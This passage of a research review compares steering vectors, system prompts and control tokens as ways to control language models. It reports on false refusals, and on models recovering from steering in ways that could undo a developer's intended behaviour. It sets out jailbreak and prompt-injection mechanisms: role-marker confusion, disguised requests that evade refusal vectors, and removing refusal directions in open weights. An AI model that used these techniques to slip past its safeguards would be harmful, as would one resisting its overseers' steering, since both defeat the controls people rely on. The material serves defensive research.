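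"Misalignment" may also be too broad a word for what these tests measured. The requests were openly harmful, so a high score means that the model stopped refusing them. In Betley and colleagues' work, fine-tuned models expressed harmful views when asked open-ended questions, sometimes while still refusing direct harmful requests. The results are good evidence that a vector from one narrow task can weaken refusals across many subjects, but weaker evidence that it changes a model's apparent values.

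### What a model says and what it does

Asking a model about itself would be an easy way to look for side effects. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers can be trusted. They steered four models and measured risk-taking in two games where a player can pursue a larger reward at a greater risk of losing it. They also gave the steered models two questionnaires, one about personality and one about willingness to take risks.

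They counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random vectors in the intended direction.

| Source of the vector | Effects on behaviour | Effects on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |
| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |

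Much of the instructions' effect on behaviour came from surface cues such as references to large quantities, so they are less of an exception than they appear. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed the directions for twelve such cues, 32% of the effect remained. The directions that changed behaviour were nearly at right angles to those that changed self-report, and removing one group from the other left 92% to 102% of the effect.

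A questionnaire can misjudge a steered model because steering can change what the model reports about itself separately from how it behaves. Suppose adding the vector (1, 0) raises the risk a model reports and adding (0, 1) raises the risk it takes. Adding (2, −1) then makes the model describe itself as more reckless while it acts more cautiously. Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by combining a self-report vector with a behaviour vector. When both vectors pushed the same way, reports and behaviour moved together 91% of the time. When they reversed the self-report vector, reports and behaviour moved in opposite directions 77% of the time, and at least 69% of the time in every model.

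Each game tested only a single decision, not a long task. A vector made from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other, so it did not capture a general willingness to take risks. Prompts ranked in a similar order to the vectors, which suggests that the problem is not specific to steering. A developer who uses either method to give a model a cautious persona should test the model's decisions as well as how it describes itself.

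### Side effects of prompts and control tokens

Prompts can reduce a model's ability without making its text less fluent. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) describes tests of twelve personas on six models. Every expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the shortest lowered it least. On a test of written answers, scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for the humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. This may be because the persona draws the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

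In the same tests, a "safety monitor" persona increased refusals of attacks, by up to 17.7% on one benchmark. That figure does not show whether the persona also made the model refuse harmless requests more often.

A description of the user can affect a model's accuracy. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested six models and reports that descriptions unrelated to the question reduced accuracy on biomedical questions by up to 55% of its original value, while relevant ones sometimes helped. The experiments didn't include a steering vector for the same persona, so they don't show which method would reduce accuracy more.

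There is much less evidence on control tokens. Radevski and colleagues found that their trained tokens produced answers as good as those from written instructions, but they did not look for changes in other behaviours. Training the whole model, unlike training a single embedding, can have side effects that remain when the token is absent. Korbak and colleagues' marked models lost some ability to write code. In Cao and colleagues' control experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on secure code, with no harmful content, raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 9.9% on one set of requests and 15% on the other. A developer who fine-tunes a whole model to teach it a token should therefore test it with and without the token.

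## Resistance to adversarial override

How well a control resists an adversary depends on what the adversary can change. Most adversaries can only add text. They may type it themselves or, in an attack called prompt injection, hide instructions in a webpage or email that the model later reads. Some adversaries can write the whole prompt, including the special tokens that mark its parts. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can also change its weights and activations.

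| What the adversary can change | Control token in the input | System prompt | Steering vector on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages or retrieved documents | Stays in place, but competes with later text | Stays in place, but competes with later text | Stays in place, but text can push activations the other way |
| The whole prompt, including special tokens | The adversary can delete or replace it | The adversary can delete or replace it | Stays in place, but text can push activations the other way |
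| Weights and activations | The adversary can remove it | The adversary can remove it | The adversary can remove it |

A control can survive because the adversary cannot access it, or because it keeps working under attack. A steering vector on a company's server has the first kind of protection, as would any other file there. The second kind depends on steering itself, and only tests with hostile input can show whether the vector has it.

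### Why a system prompt competes with later text

A language model divides its attention among the system prompt, user messages and retrieved documents, so an instruction's share falls as later text accumulates. An adversary can exploit this by adding more text that supports a conflicting request. The standard architecture does not reserve any attention for the developer's instructions.

Developers therefore train models to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues proposed this instruction hierarchy in 2024. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order that OpenAI now uses: system, developer, user, tool. They define it as a rule for narrowing the set of acceptable responses. Start with B as the set of all responses, take the roles in order, and let C be the set of responses that a role's instructions allow:

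B ← B ∩ C if some response satisfies both; otherwise B stays as it is

If the system message requires JSON and the user asks for fewer than 50 words, the model should follow both instructions. If the user asks for plain prose instead of JSON, the instructions conflict, and the model should ignore the user's request.

*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) explains that to follow this rule, a model has to find the instructions in its context and work out which ones are overridden by higher-ranking instructions. The model can fail at either step, or do both correctly and still write the wrong response.

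### How often models follow the hierarchy

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured compliance in 32 model configurations. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. When text returned by a tool conflicted with the user's request, they followed the user's request 69.6% of the time. Without a conflict, they succeeded in more than 96% of cases, so most of the failures come from the conflict rather than the difficulty of the task.

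Resistance varied widely by model and by type of instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every instruction hidden in tool text, while Qwen 3 235B resisted only 5.4% of them. On average across all the models, resistance was 80.3% for hidden instructions to disclose information, but only 49.8% for those to change the language or format of the answer. Models may have learned to recognise dangerous requests better than they have learned to ignore instructions from tools in general.

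Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised average compliance with the system prompt from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of direct requests. Compliance fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal to give, but the models may not have broken the original rule more often, because a response now had to meet both requirements to pass.

Later models do better on their developers' own tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the largest GPT-5.6 model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by an automated attacker and 3.77% of attacks through retrieved content. But a low failure rate per attempt is weak protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3.77% chance each time would have about an even chance of succeeding within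 18 attempts, though real attempts are not independent.

A model can also follow an instruction in the system prompt for reasons other than the system prompt's higher rank. *How Language Models Choose Sides* controls for this by comparing the results with those from putting the same two conflicting instructions in the user's message. Only three of eight models followed an instruction clearly more often when it was in the system prompt. The gain was largest in Gemma-4-31B, at 45 percentage points. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B followed the instruction less often when it was there. An adversarial style of user message reduced the two Llamas' compliance almost to zero, but compliance did not fall nearly as far in the three models that followed system prompt instructions more often.

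### Training the hierarchy

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning on simple tasks whose results a program can check. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them in response to the trained model's failures. Robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1% on average across 16 tests, and from 63.8% to 88.2% against people who adapted their attacks. The training included harmless requests that resembled forbidden ones, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything that looked suspicious. Its science and mathematics scores stayed about the same, but its win rate in a comparison of chat responses fell from 71% to 66%, and its user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

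*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a training set made from pairs of conflicting text-processing instructions. For each pair, a program can compute both the response to prefer and the one to reject.

*HIPO* (March 2026) treats obedience to the system prompt as a constraint. One judge scores how well each response follows the system prompt, and a separate judging step scores how well it serves the user. Training maximises the user score while requiring an average system score of at least 0.7. It does so by adding the two scores, after standardising each, with a weight on the system score that changes as training proceeds:

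weight ← max(0, weight − η × (average system score − 0.7))

With a step size η of 0.5, a batch that averages 0.5 raises the weight by 0.1, and one that averages 0.9 lowers it by 0.1. Training therefore concentrates on the user again once the model is obedient enough.

On conflicting instructions, HIPO raised Qwen3-8B's system score from 0.60 to 0.70 and its user score from 0.27 to 0.72. Llama-3.2-3B had a system score of 0.70 and a user score of 0.56 under HIPO, compared with 0.85 and 0.21 when trained on the system score alone.

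The accompanying shift in attention was consistent but small. In Qwen3-1.7B, the share of attention that the examined heads gave to the system prompt just before the model responded rose from 82.2% before training to 82.7% afterwards, while the share for the user's message fell from 9.9% to 9.5%. The study did not test whether this shift causes the better compliance, and much of the improvement may come from how the model uses the information after attending to it.

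The same small model also became harder to jailbreak, that is, to talk out of its safety training. With a safety system prompt, one set of attacks succeeded 30.6% of the time before training and 22.6% after, a fall of 8 points. Without the safety prompt, the success rate fell 6 points, from 48.5% to 42.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on the model following a safety prompt more closely.

### Role markers as a boundary

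Chat models use reserved tokens to mark where the system prompt, a user's message or a tool's output begins. These tokens protect the order of priority among these sources only if users cannot insert them and the model relies on them more than on style and content to judge where text came from.

Resistance to override depends first on whether an adversary can submit the raw prompt. A chat service can convert whatever a user types into ordinary tokens, even if it looks like a role marker. Someone who can submit the raw prompt can label any text as the system's or leave out the developer's instructions. They can also change control tokens in the input, such as a switch for reasoning. A refusal token that the model generates is safe only while the developer's software controls how the response begins. Training a model to obey its system prompt helps an adversary who can write that prompt. *HIPO*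 warns that a malicious author of the system prompt could use this obedience to get harmful content.

The second condition depends on how the model represents roles. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put each passage of web text inside the markers for five roles in turn (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool), then trained linear probes to identify the role from the activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probes could learn only what the markers changed.

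The probes' results on a conversation depended mostly on the style of the text. On average, they assigned the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning when it had the correct markers, 83% when it had none, and 85% when the markers labelled it as a user's message. In four models, they assigned text written like a user's message a 76% to 88% probability of being a user's, even inside markers for tool output. For system prompts, position mattered more than style. The probability that text was a system prompt fell the later it appeared, and adding system markers made no difference.

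These readings also correlated with whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent through a webpage, the success rate rose from 2% for the hidden commands that the probe scored as least like a user's message to 70% for those it scored as most like one.

The probes used by Ye and colleagues support the claim that style moves activations along the same directions as the role markers. Ye and colleagues conclude more broadly that the model's representations do not preserve the boundary between roles, but the model could still hold the true role along another direction that the probes do not measure. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that a probe on Llama-3.1-8B predicted which side would win a conflict with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% from the type and wording of the instructions alone. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports that models encode the outcome of system–user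 conflicts earlier and more strongly than that of conflicts between people of different social standing. A model may thus represent a conflict clearly and still follow the wrong side.

Role probes are also imperfect detectors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to newer Qwen and Gemma models, and they scored between 0.63 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

No comparable body of tests exists for trained control tokens that set a behaviour. Since such a token acts through attention, later text should weaken its effect much as it weakens the effect of an instruction. An experimenter could check this by training a token to imitate a system prompt and testing both against the same adversarial messages.

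### Steering against hostile text

A user cannot delete a steering vector that the server adds, and a vector added at every position does not weaken as the conversation grows. But the user's text still determines the activation before the server adds the vector. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along the refusal direction exceeds 2, and steering adds 3. If a plainly harmful request produces an activation of 1, steering raises it to 4 and the model refuses. If an adversary disguises the request so that it produces an activation of −2, steering raises it only to 1 and the model complies.

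Wu and colleagues trained vectors on preferences between responses and compared them with system prompts as ways to keep something out of a model's answers. The score again runs from 0 to 2 and combines success with fluency and relevance. Without an attack, prompts did better, scoring 1.297 against the vectors' 1.035 in Gemma-3-12B. Wu and colleagues then tested 20 rules about wording and format, with the user's message telling the model to disregard the rules.

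| Under attack | System prompt before the user's message | System prompt after it | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.275 | 0.135 | 0.734 |

Prompting did worse on the larger model, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better also follows the adversary's instructions better. In the older Gemma-2 models, the steering vector beat the prompt at one of the two layers tested and lost at the other, so its advantage depends on the choice of layer. The tests with and without an attack used different rules, so they don't show how much the attacks weakened either method.

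Against an attack made up of many examples of rule-breaking answers, the vector worked much better than a system prompt placed at the start, and about as well as one placed after the user's message. The formula of Bigelow and colleagues implies that enough examples can still outweigh a vector of fixed strength.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2025) converted defensive prompts into steering vectors, which worked significantly better than the prompts. The vectors also increased the model's attention to the harmful question. The paper suggests that a prompt's effect weakens as it passes through the model's layers, whereas a vector is added at full strength at the layer where it is needed.

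Steering can also reinforce a system prompt. *How Language Models Choose Sides* reports that a vector made Llama-3.1-8B side with the system prompt in conflicts more often, raising compliance from 13% to 53% of intelligible responses. The vector was the average of four probe directions, one for each kind of conflict. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised compliance to only 16%, and two of the eight test conditions didn't improve even with the best vector. The conflicts tested were over matters such as tense and list style, and the results may differ for safety rules.

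### False refusals and weakened defences

A refusal vector added to every request also causes false refusals. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, describe two common remedies. One refines the vector so that it matches harmful requests more closely, but still adds it to everything. The other adds the vector only when the activation looks harmful enough. Their own method learns a matrix Δ that computes the push from the activation:

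h ← h + λΔh

where λ is the strength. They choose Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones.

Suppose harmless activations are (1, 0) and (3, 0), a harmful one is (2, 1), and the refusal vector is (3, 0). If the matrix Δ has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 0), the push it produces has three times the activation's second number in first place and zero in second. The harmless activations therefore get no push, and the harmful one gets (3, 0). Sheng and colleagues report better defence than earlier steering methods, with general abilities largely intact. However, the guarantee of no push covers only activations like the harmless ones used to build the matrix, and an attack can weaken the push by making a harmful request's activation resemble them. A disguised request at (2, 0.2) would get a push of only (0.6, 0).

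*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a detector that turns on refusal steering when it detects an attack. Attack success fell from 93.5% to 5.5% on one standard set of harmful requests, and from 97.5% to 6.5% against an automatically optimised attack. A random direction of the same size did not produce refusals. At first the detector also flagged 78% of harmless requests written in the style of an attack. After training on difficult harmless examples, it flagged none of those tested. Steering is applied only when the detector flags a request, which protects the model's abilities but leaves any attack that evades the detector unsteered.

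A single direction may capture only part of a good defence. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) took a direction from models trained to resist jailbreaks and added it to the original models. With this change, Gemma refused about 34% of jailbreaks and GPT-OSS about 53%. The rate of false refusals varied between models, and GPT-OSS's outputs on harmless requests were too poor to assess.

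Steering vectors that make a model less cautious can also make it easier to jailbreak, and ordinary safety tests can miss this. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. A difference-in-means vector raised the share of these requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered from 84% to 92%. Its safety score on plainly harmful requests fell only from 97% to 93%, but its score on harmful requests with a jailbreak added fell from 55% to 27%. Steering also made the other three models easier to jailbreak. A method designed to preserve proper refusals had the same problem, lowering Llama's score on the jailbreak test to 30%.

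Goyal and Daumé examined the activations of Qwen2.5-7B to find the cause. Jailbreaks moved the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones, so a vector that made the model more willing to answer harmless requests also made it more willing to answer harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak. Testing a steered model only on undisguised requests would not have revealed this.

### Access to weights and activations

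Anyone with the model's weights can remove any of the three controls. Keeping the weights private prevents this, but the methods themselves don't provide that protection.

Anyone with access to a model's activations can reverse a steering defence. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that the same refusal vector pushes a model towards refusal or compliance depending on its sign. Removing the refusal direction is a widely used way to suppress refusals in open models. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that training on refusals with more varied openings can weaken this attack, because refusal then depends less on a single direction. This makes the mechanism more robust, but someone who has the weights can still use further training instead.

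Some models partly recover from steering on their own. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while steering the models towards an unrelated topic at every generated token. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by discussing body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and began a better answer, although the steering continued.

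Under steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of responses, and the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, Llama-3.3-70B never restarted in 7,892 responses. Instructing it to stop and return to the subject if it drifted raised its rate under steering to 14.8%. These figures count only explicit restarts, so they would have missed any recovery without one.

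The model seems to detect the problem mainly from its own text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it corrected itself more often than a steered model did, and nearly always succeeded. But the text does not fully explain the improvement after a correction. Under the same steering, answers improved about twice as much after a spontaneous correction as after an on-topic opening of the same length that the researchers supplied. Switching off 26 internal features associated with self-correction reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, so these features cause part of the effect but not most of it.

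A recovery rate of 3.8% offers little protection against someone who controls the activations. They could also steer harder, since recovery became rarer when stronger steering made the text incoherent. The effect may matter more to developers who steer for safety, because McKenzie and colleagues point out that the model cannot distinguish hostile steering from helpful steering and so might also undo a behaviour the developer wanted. They tested only steering towards irrelevant topics, so whether a model resists a refusal vector in the same way is unknown.
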